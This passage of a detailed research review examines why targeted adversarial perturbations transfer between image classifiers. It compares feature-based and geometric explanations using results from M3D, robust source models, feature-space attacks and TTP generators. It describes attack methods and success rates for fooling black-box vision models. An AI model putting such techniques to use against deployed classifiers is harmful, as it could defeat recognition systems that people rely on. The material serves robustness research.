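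But two good classifiers can disagree about nearly all adversarial images. In M3D's own results, the ordinary ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 98.3% of the adversarial images, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 assigned it to 0.85%. If $H$ contains both, the worst disagreement is at least 97.5%, and the theorem can't guarantee a success rate above 0.85%. Comparing the two source models can't reveal this, because they are only one pair in $H$.

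The method works much better than its guarantee. With one fixed ResNet-50 as the source model, the generator's images succeeded on DenseNet-121 81.7% of the time. With two source models that could change, the rate was 85.1%, and training them to disagree raised it to 94.4%. Both explanations can account for this improvement, as they can for the improvements from ensembles and random resizing, so only the test of the perturbation without the image provides evidence about content.

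### Averaging 2,700 perturbations until shapes appear

People usually see only noise in a perturbation from a single network. Menn and colleagues suspected that it also contains recognisable shapes, hidden by noise and split up among networks that have each learned only part of them. Their average over 270 networks, described earlier, used ten copies of each photograph per network, each with different random noise added:

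$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i\big(x + N_{ij}\big), \qquad m = 270,\; n = 10$$

Here $V_i$ is the perturbation computed on network $i$, and $N_{ij}$ is the added noise. If the unwanted parts of the 2,700 perturbations were all independent, averaging would shrink them to about a fiftieth of their original size. The added noise doesn't seem to create the shapes, because fainter versions appeared when the researchers averaged over the networks alone.

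The clearest shapes came from untargeted attacks. The averaged perturbation for a photograph of a shark shows the shark's outline with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph weakens the contrast that makes the shark recognisable. The researchers inverted 200 such perturbations, scaled them up and asked people to choose a label for each from a list of 20. Participants chose the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, choosing from the same list, was right for 56% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network.

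This is strong evidence that people can recognise the *true* class in the averaged perturbations. That helps explain untargeted transfer, but not why networks agree on "sea lion".

The researchers also tested whether the shapes cause the errors. They divided each averaged perturbation along the outline of the photographed object and used the two parts as separate attacks. The part inside the outline reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack method. The part outside reduced it only to between 61% and 69%, although it covered a larger area. But the inside part also includes any patterns that people can't recognise, so the test shows only that changes to the object matter more than changes to the background, which would probably be true of any effective attack.

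The paper shows two examples of targeted attacks. In the first, a Siamese cat becomes a "tiger" as its fur and blue eyes turn orange and its stripes become clearer. In the second, a hen becomes a "cock", with a larger and redder crest, brighter feathers and a green patch below the head. To display the perturbations, the researchers enlarged them until the largest change was half the full range of colour values, about eight times the usual limit. They did not ask people to label these images, so the evidence is two pictures and the researchers' description of them.

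Menn and colleagues deliberately chose closely related classes. When the classes are very different, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to turn one into the other. They report that different networks then produce different features, which tend to cancel out when averaged. They think this is also why targeted attacks transfer poorly. The choice of related classes is a serious limitation here, because most tests of targeted transfer use target classes unrelated to the photograph.

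The perturbations from Chuan Liu's team did show antlers and cargo on photographs of other things, but the team computed one perturbation for all 64 networks together. Averaging perturbations computed separately for each network can combine different ways of making a car more like a snake, which may have little in common. For a targeted attack to transfer, the black-box model only has to respond to the features produced by attacking the source model, even if attacking the black-box model directly would produce others, just as a person might recognise a snake from its head or from its scales. The cancelling features therefore don't refute the feature explanation, but they leave good evidence for visible patterns only with related classes and with large ensembles attacked together.

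### Can people guess the network's answer?

Other researchers have tested people more systematically, though mostly with images that are not faint perturbations of photographs. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, seven with about 200 online participants each and one with 400. They told most participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers.

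Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which an algorithm had generated from scratch so that a network would confidently classify them as something such as a "bagel". Others were handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a small visible patch of noise in a corner, and computer models of objects with altered surface textures.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this exaggerates the agreement. A participant who matched the network on only two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and by this standard even 45% of blindfolded participants would agree. They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the network gave the same answer:

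| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, against a random label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, against the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, all labels shown | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a visible patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
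| Objects with altered textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row but often modest. With 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and a few images that plainly looked like their class, such as a chain-link fence, raised the average.

In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the fooling images and replaced the random wrong labels with classes that share an obvious visual feature. An image with a bright orange curve, which the network called "volcano", now came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. People apparently notice a feature like the orange curve and rule out the labels that don't fit it, but can't tell which of the remaining labels the network chose.

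The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is close to a worst case. The result also weakens the feature explanation less than it weakens the claim that people and networks see alike. An orange curve may well occur with volcanoes in real photographs, even if it also occurs with lighters. A network has learned how strongly each pattern predicts each class and can use that to tell the two apart, whereas a person has to guess.

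Zhou and Firestone conjecture that people will tend to judge that an attack's images resemble the target class if the attack makes visible changes and transfers reliably to systems that recognise objects as well as people do. They suggest that shared visual features may help explain why adversarial images transfer. Dujmović and colleagues tested fooling images that deceived several networks at once and found that agreement between people and the networks was still low and variable. This counts against the conjecture, at least for images built from scratch.

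Neither team claims that people can recognise the target class in a faint perturbation spread over a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the best-known example, an altered photograph of a panda, even when choosing from a short list. But they note that this might be because human eyesight is limited, since some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen. So these experiments support the first meaning of "semantics", something a person could recognise, only for some images with visible changes.

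An experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in 2018 came closer to treating people as a black-box model. They added a model of the human retina to each of several networks, computed targeted perturbations on the networks together, and showed people the altered photographs for 60 to 70 milliseconds. According to Menn and colleagues, people's accuracy fell by about 10%. This suggests that perturbations that work on several networks can also affect human vision when people see an image only briefly. But the attack included a model of the retina, so the result doesn't show that ordinary transferable perturbations would do the same.

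### Why amplification weakens the evidence

M3D's test and the pictures of the tiger and the cock have the same weakness because the researchers amplified the perturbations first. A network doesn't respond in proportion to a pattern's strength. Suppose a unit inside the black-box model detects whiskers and stays at zero until their contrast exceeds 20 levels. Whiskers drawn at 10 levels then have no effect on the network. Amplifying them eight times raises their contrast to 80 levels, and the network may well classify the image as a sea lion. The whiskers are in the perturbation, but they didn't help the original attack succeed.

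Amplification can also hide what makes an attack work. An amplified perturbation on a plain background looks unlike anything in the training photographs, so the network may give its default answer. In the M3D table, the faint perturbation with its photograph always did better than the amplified perturbation without the photograph. A perturbation may also work by strengthening something already in the photograph. For example, it might turn the pug's dark muzzle into a sea lion's nose, an effect that would disappear without the pug.

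A stricter test would add the perturbation, at its original strength, to photographs the attacker didn't use and give the results to networks the attacker didn't use either. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with universal perturbations, which almost never produced the target class outside the VGG family. Repeating it with M3D's perturbations would show whether the patterns that other networks recognise at high strength also work within the budget, but nobody seems to have done this.

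## Source models trained to be slightly robust

M3D improved transfer partly by retraining its source models during the attack. An attacker can also choose a better source model beforehand. If the feature explanation is right, adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand perturbations, should make a source model better for targeted attacks, and a little of this training may help more than a lot. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested both predictions.

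### How strong the training is

The strength of adversarial training is the largest perturbation allowed in the attack that the network faces while it learns. Here it is a limit on the length of the perturbation, with colour values running from 0 to 1:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}$$

The experiment used ten versions of ResNet-50, with strengths of 0 (ordinary training), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5.

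These perturbations are small. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes each colour value by about 0.07 levels on the 0–255 scale, and one of length 5 changes it by about 3.3 levels. The transfer attack could change every value by 16 levels, which allows a length of about 24. A network trained at strength 0.1 has therefore learned only to ignore the faintest patterns and has no real protection against the attack.

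### Success rises, then falls

Springer and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs, each from a different class, and gave each one a different random target class. They used the attack of Zhengyu Zhao's team, with random resizing, gradient smoothing, momentum and 300 rounds. The black-box models were eight convolutional networks and four transformers, all without adversarial training. The table shows targeted success rates for six of them, at three training strengths of the source model:

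| Black-box model | Logit loss, 0 | Logit loss, 0.1 | Logit loss, 1 | Cross-entropy, 0 | Cross-entropy, 0.1 | Cross-entropy, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 40.5% | 78.8% | 69.9% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 69.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 50.8% | 58.2% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 4.6% | 45.8% | 66.6% |
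| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 19.9% |

Slight robustness helped in every row. With the logit loss, all eight convolutional networks were easiest to attack from the source model trained at strength 0.1, while ViT and CLIP were easier to attack from the one trained at strength 1. The 78.8% on VGG-16 is close to the 80.5% that L2T reached in the 2026 benchmark from an ordinary ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the networks' weights differ between the two tests. Still, changing the source model's training seems to help about as much as several years of work on attack methods.

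Success kept falling at strengths above 1. In line with the feature explanation, Springer and colleagues say this happens because a very robust source model ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged. Consistent with this, success against adversarially trained black-box models rose substantially with the source model's robustness.

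In the table, when the attack used cross-entropy, six of the eight convolutional networks were easier to attack from the source model at strength 1 than from the one at 0.1. A source model ignores the same features whichever loss the attacker uses, so those features cannot be the only factor that determines which strength works best. The fixed budget may also matter. A very robust network is harder to push towards "sea lion", so a perturbation of 16 levels may contain less evidence for that class, even as measured by the source model itself.

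### Copying a whole representation

A successful targeted attack shows only that two networks agree on one class. To find out how much else they share, the researchers attacked the source model's penultimate layer, which outputs the list of numbers used to compute the logits. They took a photograph of, say, a teapot, and perturbed a photograph of something else until the source model's lists for the two images were similar. They then gave the teapot photograph and the perturbed photograph to a black-box model and measured the cosine similarity between its lists for them. They repeated this for 9,900 pairs of photographs per source model, with the usual perturbation budget of 16/255.

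| Black-box model | Strength 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

The table has no figures for unaltered pairs, so a value such as CLIP's 0.529 is hard to interpret by itself. The changes along each row are more informative. They roughly track targeted success, and on VGG-16 the strongest source model does no better than the ordinary one. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every ordinary network they tested, while ordinary networks share surprisingly few with each other.

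If two networks shared only the location of the sea lion region's boundary, there would be no reason to expect the whole list to match better. But this is still a transfer attack with a more detailed goal, so anything else that makes attacks transfer better would also raise these cosines.

### Fine details of visible patterns

The same researchers had proposed an explanation for why an ordinary network would have more in common with a slightly robust one than with another ordinary one in a companion paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021). They argue that many non-robust features respond to fine details of the patterns that robust features respond to, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to statistical accidents of the dataset unrelated to the visible animal.

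To test this, they trained networks on mislabelled adversarial images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They then built test images that should contain only robust ones:

1. They took a test photograph, for example of a horse, and recorded the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network.
2. They started from a randomly chosen photograph and changed it until the same network gave nearly the same numbers.
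3. They labelled the result "horse". The starting photograph was random, so only the patterns that the robust network uses should predict the label.

A network that had learned only non-robust features should do no better than chance on these images if those features were unrelated to the visible animal. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, depending on the robustness of the network used to make the images. Robust features can leak into the random-label set, so the researchers repeated the test with shifted labels, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 14%. On ImageNet-9, a small version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it was 22% to 24%, where chance is 11%.

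Springer and colleagues rightly point out that the shifted-label figures are lower bounds, since anything the network learned about visible content lowers its score. The ImageNet-9 result is reasonably convincing, but the CIFAR-10 result is weak. Neither result shows that most non-robust features are tied to visible patterns, only that some are.

An invented example shows how this could explain the peak. Suppose photographs of sea lions contain ten small details that identify the animal, and each ordinary network has learned three of them at random. Two ordinary networks then share 0.9 details on average, so an attack on one changes about one detail that the other uses. A slightly robust network can't rely on only three details, because an attacker could reverse them, so it uses all ten. An attack on it has to change most of the ten, including most of the three that any ordinary network uses.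 A network trained to be much more robust uses only the animal's outline, so an attack on it doesn't change the details that ordinary networks use.

A result in the companion paper fits this example. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the test images made using another ordinary network, 79.9% of those made using a slightly robust network (trained at strength 1/16), and 56.3% of those made using a network trained at strength 1.

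### Do robust networks become alike?

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, compared networks of different architectures directly. Comparing networks on ordinary photographs can make them seem more alike than they are. If one network recognises dogs by their ears and another by their fur, both respond to the same photographs, because dogs have both. The researchers therefore altered unrelated images, as in the companion paper, adding only the patterns that one network uses, and looked at how the other network responded.

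By this measure, different architectures were much less alike than people had thought, but they became more alike as they became more robust. The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was also asymmetric, as it is in the invented example. There, an attack on the slightly robust network changes most of the details an ordinary network uses, but an attack on an ordinary network changes only three of the ten details the robust network uses.

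This supports the feature explanation, though not independently, since Springer and Kenyon worked on all three papers. It may also imply more than the other results support. In *a better index of similarity*, a summary of the work, Jones writes that a network's similarity to every other architecture rises with its robustness, however robust the other network is. Taken literally, this means that a source model at strength 3 should have more in common with ordinary networks than one at strength 0.1. Yet both targeted success and the match between representations had fallen by strength 3.

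A separate team, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), has since checked the claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using four measures of similarity and three datasets. On the altered images, robust networks were more alike on all three datasets. On ordinary photographs, the trend held for ImageNet but not consistently for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The networks' predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less as robustness rose. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into logits. When they trained a replacement for that layer on the same representations, the networks agreed more often, even though they became less accurate.

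So two networks can have similar features and still produce different outputs from them. However, the study only compared networks of equal training strength, whereas targeted transfer to an ordinary black-box model depends on how a slightly robust network compares with an ordinary one.

### A smoother source model

The rival explanation is geometric and doesn't mention patterns at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute the peak to two properties of the source model that change at different rates. (The first author is Yechao Zhang, who did not lead the work on photographs acting as noise.)

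One property this training gives the source model is smoothness, meaning that the gradient of the loss changes direction slowly as the image changes. A direction that works at the original image then still works farther away, whereas on a rougher model the attack keeps following small variations in the loss that other networks don't share. This resembles the argument about flat regions around the adversarial image, except that here training makes the source model smooth before the attack begins.

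Adversarial training should have this effect. Let $\sigma$ be the largest curvature of the loss at a photograph, that is, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is at a local minimum there, the most that a perturbation within the training limit can add to it is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}^2$$

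Curvature contributes a term to the loss increase equal to half the curvature times the square of the perturbation strength. With a curvature of 10, this term is 0.05 at strength 0.1 and 1.25 at strength 0.5. Training minimises the loss after the perturbation, so it penalises curvature, and does so more heavily at greater strength.

The other property is gradient similarity, the cosine between the source model's gradient and the black-box model's. Yechao Zhang's team expected adversarial training to reduce it, because the source model learns from altered photographs and ordinary black-box models don't.

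In three training runs at each strength of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, curvature dropped steeply at low strengths and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined gradually throughout. A little adversarial training therefore makes the source model much smoother and reduces gradient similarity only slightly. Stronger training reduces similarity further and adds hardly any more smoothness.

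These measurements do not cover targeted attacks. Both use the loss for the true class, so they describe how two networks stop classifying an image as a pug rather than how they come to classify it as a sea lion. The accompanying theorem is also for untargeted attacks, and the paper only states that the targeted case is similar.

### Targeted success without adversarial training

The paper does report targeted success rates, and they include source models that became smoother in other ways. Two of the methods penalise the network for being sensitive to small changes in the image, one through the gradient of the loss and the other through the gradients of the logits. A third is sharpness-aware training, which perturbs the weights. The table gives the rates on VGG-16 with a budget of 16/255:

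| Training of the source model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.5% | 33.6% |
| Adversarial | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 86.7% | 84.5% |
| Penalty on the logit gradients | 88.9% | 82.5% |
| Sharpness-aware | 90.9% | 76.0% |
| Sharpness-aware, with the penalty on the logit gradients | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| Label smoothing (mildest setting) | 16.7% | 4.0% |

Some of these rates varied widely between training runs, by up to 14 points for the loss-gradient penalty on ImageNette, so small differences mean little. But a source model clearly doesn't need adversarial training to become much better at targeted transfer.

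But smoothness alone isn't enough for targeted transfer. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less certain of the right answer, made the source models smoother and nearly eliminated targeted transfer. Yechao Zhang's team attribute this to a large drop in gradient similarity. Smoothness also doesn't predict which of the successful methods is best. On CIFAR-10, the two penalties produced much smoother networks than sharpness-aware training, yet sharpness-aware training beat the penalty on the loss gradient in all twelve targeted comparisons. On ImageNette, sharpness-aware training lost ten of the twelve.

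The penalties don't separate the two explanations well, because a network that reacts less to small changes is also more robust and should rely less on fragile patterns. Sharpness-aware training is a better test. Crawford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it made adversarial bugs rarer but left the features as easy to manipulate as before. If so, a model can become a better source by having fewer quirks for the attack to exploit, without learning more robust features. In the earlier example of shared and private gradients, this would shrink the private part, so the perturbation would contain more of what other networks respond to and the gradients would be more alike. Consistent with this, Yechao Zhang's team found that sharpness-aware training brought a network's gradients closer to those of networks trained in every other way they tried.

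### What would tell the two apart

The two accounts largely agree about why success falls at high strengths. A network that has stopped using non-robust features will have gradients unlike those of networks that still use them, so the loss of gradient similarity and the loss of shared features may be the same change.

The two papers disagree about why success rises at first. Springer and colleagues say the source model comes to share more with ordinary networks, whereas Yechao Zhang's team found that it becomes less like them from the start. Both can be right, because they measured different things. Zhang's team compared gradients on unaltered photographs, while Springer and colleagues compared representations of images at the end of a 300-round attack. A smoother source model could improve that attack without any change in the model's features.

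It would be useful to start by measuring gradient similarity for the *target* class. If slight robustness makes two networks' sea lion gradients more similar while their pug gradients become less similar, the feature explanation accounts for the rise and the geometric one needs amending. If the sea lion gradients also become less similar, smoothness is the better explanation. Another test would compare source models that are equally smooth but were trained differently, and train new networks on their perturbations with shifted labels. The feature explanation predicts that the source models whose perturbations best train a new network to recognize real sea lions will also have the highest targeted success.

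The 2025 study by Klabunde and colleagues doesn't settle this question, because its main experiments compare representations and predictions and include no transfer attacks. But its networks with retrained final layers could be used to test it. Retraining the final layer moves a network's decision boundaries without changing the features beneath them. If targeted examples transferred much better between two networks after the retraining, that would show that the position of the boundaries matters even when the features stay the same.

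## Black-box models with different labels or training data

Testing an attack on a black-box model with classes that the source model lacks separates the effects of boundaries and features more clearly. If the attack produces one of those classes, such as "campsite", agreement between the two models' output boundaries can't be the whole cause. Clarifai's "cherry" for a rose hip in 2016 was weaker evidence of this, because the researchers had to judge by eye which labels were close enough. Nathan Inkawhich's team at Duke University later ran the test with exact class lists, using their own attack, which works on the source model's internal layers instead of its class scores.

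### Moving an image inside the network

The first version comes from Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. To turn a pug into a sea lion, the attacker takes one real photograph of a sea lion, $x_t$, and picks a layer $\ell$ of the source model. The attack changes the pug until the activations at that layer come close to those for the sea lion:

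$$\min_{\delta} \; \big\| f_\ell(x+\delta) - f_\ell(x_t) \big\|_2$$

Researchers call this a feature-space attack. "Feature" here means a network's activations at some layer, not a pattern that predicts a class in real data, so the success of such attacks doesn't by itself support the feature explanation.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 18 levels, the attack transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 for 75.1% of images, compared with 42.5% for the best attack on the output layer. On ImageNet the two rates were 2.6% and 2.3%, although the new attack caused some kind of error on 80.6% of the images, compared with 47.8% for the output-layer attack.

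Many of the ImageNet attacks failed even on the source model. The black-box model assigned 2.6% of all images to the target class, and 8.6% of the images that the source model assigned to that class. The attack therefore reached the target class on the source model for at most about 30% of images. A single photograph represents a class poorly because its activations also reflect other details, such as the rock, the water and the animal's pose in a photograph of a sea lion.

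In 2020, the same group replaced the single photograph with a learned description of the class, in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. For each class and layer, they trained a small network $g_{\ell,t}$ to estimate from the layer's activations whether a photograph shows class $t$. The strongest version of the attack maximises

$$g_{\ell,t}\big(f_\ell(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x)\|_2}$$

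The first term is the estimated probability of the target class, and the second rewards moving the activations far from where they started. When target classes were drawn from all 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 30.9% of the time when transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, compared with 2.2% for the best output-layer attack.

### Why the middle layers work best

The researchers attacked one layer at a time. For both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, the best layer was near the middle of the fourteen they tried, whichever network served as the black-box model. Perturbations computed at the earliest layers caused many errors but seldom produced the target class. Perturbations computed at the last layers strongly changed the source model's last layers, but not necessarily the black-box model's. At the best layers, the perturbation raised the estimated probability of the target class throughout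 both networks.

They suggest that a network first builds up patterns useful for the task and then processes them in ways specific to that network, and that transfer peaks where the second stage begins. They also measured how closely the small networks' estimates match the source model's final output, and the match improves sharply just after the layers where transfer peaks. Because this measurement doesn't depend on transfer, using it to locate the change between stages avoids circular reasoning.

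In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) combined up to five inner layers in a single attack, with or without the usual cross-entropy loss on the output. They also varied the training data and classes of the attacker's model and the black-box model. Two of their datasets, A and B, have 15 broad classes each. They have ten classes in common but share no photographs. For example, the class "bird" contains bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies in A, and house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels in B. The attacks targeted only classes that both models had.

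The table gives targeted success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Layers attacked | Both trained on ImageNet | Source on A, black-box on B | Source on ImageNet, black-box on B | Source on A, black-box on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 3.0% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| One inner layer | 19.4% | 45.8% | 21.0% | 6.9% |
| Five inner layers | 38.6% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 12.2% |
| Five inner layers and output | 57.9% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 12.6% |

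In the last two columns, the inner-layer attack succeeded more than ten times as often as the output-layer attack. Against the black-box model trained on B, a source model also trained on B had a success rate of 78.5%, only about 15 points higher than the source model trained on A, so using different photographs mattered less than one might expect.

Adding the output layer greatly increased success when both models had the same 1,000 classes, but reduced it when the source model had 1,000 classes and the black-box model had 15. The researchers think the two models' boundaries differ too much in the second case to be useful. If so, similar output boundaries help an attack but aren't necessary for it. The drop may also come from the difference in class lists. The black-box model accepts any kind of bird as "bird", but a cross-entropy loss aimed at one species also lowers the scores of other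 species.

The gap between inner and output layers is smaller than it appears in the table, because the 3.0% for the output layer comes from a weak attack that ran for ten rounds, with momentum but without random resizing. Zhengyu Zhao's team also used only the output layer, and their logit attack reached 72.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with 300 rounds and resizing, although the photographs and settings differed.

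### No classes in common

The attack still needs something to aim at when the source model lacks the target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have …*, use a related class as a proxy:

1. The attacker sends ordinary photographs from every source class to the black-box model and counts its answers. If it often answers "snake" to photographs of lizards, "lizard" is a good proxy for "snake".
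2. The attacker computes perturbations on the source model with "lizard" as the target.
3. The attack succeeds if the black-box model classifies the altered image as "snake".

The first step takes a limited number of queries and requires only the predicted classes. The resulting table of predictions looked similar across black-box architectures, so it depends mainly on the data.

For the main experiment, the researchers formed 30 broad classes from five ImageNet classes each and divided them into two groups of 15. A ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, attacked together, had learned one group. Six black-box models had learned the other. The budget was 16/255, and these are some of the results, averaged over the six models:

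| Proxy in the source models | Target class in the black-box models | Target class, output-layer attack | Target class, inner-layer attack | Any error, inner-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | Terrier or retriever | 13.8% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Lizard | Snake | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| House cat | Big cat | 11.3% | 54.1% | 74.1% |
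| Insect | Beetle | 8.1% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| Spider | Beetle | 2.5% | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| Boat | Large vehicle | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |

If the black-box model's errors were spread evenly over its 14 wrong classes, about 7% of them would be "snake". With the inner-layer attack towards "lizard", 81% were. The output-layer attack caused far fewer errors, but 39% of them were still "snake". Its low success rate is therefore partly because it often fails to stop the model from predicting the true class, which the inner-layer attack has a separate term to do.

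A second split put all four dog classes in the source models and all the cats and vehicles in the black-box models. Success rates were generally lower, at 44.8% from "train" to "large vehicle", 22.5% from "spaniel" to "house cat" and 5.6% from "fruit" to "fungus".

The largest test transferred attacks from ImageNet to Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of place. The researchers chose twenty pairs of classes, each with one class from each collection. In eight pairs the two classes were the same, such as "volcano", and the inner-layer attack succeeded on 43.7% of images on average. In the other twelve the classes were only related, and the average was 26.4%. A random choice would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Among the related pairs, the success rate was highest for "mountain tent" and "campsite", at 59.5%, followed by "four-poster" and "bedchamber", at 55.3%. It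 was only 6.6% for "geyser" and "hot spring".

The feature explanation fits the most successful label pairs well. Photographs of campsites usually contain tents, so a pattern that predicts "mountain tent" in one dataset will tend to predict "campsite" in the other. The explanation fits the boat results less well. The black-box models often classified photographs of boats as large vehicles, yet perturbations towards "boat" almost never had that effect. Perhaps the models rely on the size of the hull or the background, while a faint perturbation adds other features of a boat, but nobody seems to have tested this.

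Success also depended on the starting photograph. The attack from "lizard" to "snake" worked on 84% of monkey photographs but only 32% of clothing photographs, and the starting classes ranked differently for other pairs. The researchers attacked only strongly related pairs, with no weakly related ones as a control. They believe that a strong relation is necessary, but the experiment shows only that it isn't sufficient.

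### Matching a whole class of photographs

All these attacks use a source model that learned from labels. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) introduced TTP, the generator method compared with the logit attack and M3D. They also trained it against a network that had learned without labels.

TTP needs about 1,300 photographs of the target class and 50,000 of anything else. The generator alters photographs from the larger set, and a fixed source network turns each altered photograph and each sea lion photograph into a list of numbers, which a formula rescales to add up to one. Call the lists $p$ and $q$. The main loss, for one pair of photographs, is

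$$\sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

which is zero only if the lists are identical. Suppose that a real sea lion gets 0.80 for "sea lion", 0.15 for "dugong" and 0.05 for "pug", and the altered pug gets 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. By the cross-entropy loss the attack has almost finished, with 0.02 left. TTP's loss is still 0.48, because the altered pug doesn't resemble a dugong as much as a real sea lion does. The generator has to imitate how the source network responds to real sea lions instead of just maximising one score.

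One further term repeats the comparison for rotated, cropped or recoloured copies, and another matches how similar the images in a batch are to one another. With ResNet-50 as the source, TTP reached 81.6% on DenseNet-121, compared with 73.6% for an earlier generator that used class scores in the ordinary way. With VGG-19 as the source and ResNet-50 as the model attacked, TTP reached 45.9%, compared with 16.2% for the earlier generator. TTP still reached 42.9% when its generator was trained to alter paintings instead of photographs.

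The lists in these results are the source network's 1,000 class scores, so Naseer and colleagues' claim that TTP doesn't depend on class boundaries is too strong here. The claim is true of the version they trained against MoCo, a network trained by contrastive learning that has no class scores. According to the paper's chart, this version beat two earlier generators trained against labelled networks. A source model with no class boundaries can therefore guide a targeted attack on a model that has them. The only class information comes from the attacker's choice of photographs of a single class.

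Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained with and without labels, which seems to conflict with this result. But they used untargeted attacks on single CIFAR-10 images, which can succeed by exploiting whatever fragile patterns the source network uses. A generator that learns from 1,300 photographs and smooths its output probably relies on coarser patterns, which both kinds of network depend on.

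The generator's unrestricted outputs give some idea of those patterns. For the target class "snowmobile", the researchers saw the vehicle's blades in the output of a generator trained against DenseNet-121 and pine trees in the output of one trained against DenseNet-169, though this is their own reading of a few pictures. Pine trees would be an example of a pattern that predicts a class in real photographs without being part of the object, and a network that ignores the background wouldn't respond to them.

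How the black-box model was trained can matter more than which classes it has. The generator trained against an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 45.4% of images against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at strength 0.1, but on only 2.0% at strength 0.5, even though both models share the source model's architecture, labels and training photographs. A simpler attack did better on the networks trained on Places365, which have different labels and training photographs from the source model.

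### The charge of leaked data

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, object that earlier targeted attacks across datasets, including TTP, weren't really tests of unknown data. Even when the attackers altered paintings, the source network had usually learned from the black-box model's own training set, or the photographs of the target class came from that set. Both are true of TTP's main results, and the version with MoCo still used target photographs from ImageNet. The objection concerns how realistic the attack is and doesn't affect the finding that a source model without class boundaries can suffice.

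It also does not apply to the test with 15 classes on each side, where the source models were trained on none of the black-box models' photographs or classes. Gonçalves and colleagues write that only untargeted attacks had previously been possible across datasets, but they overlook this test and the one on Places365.

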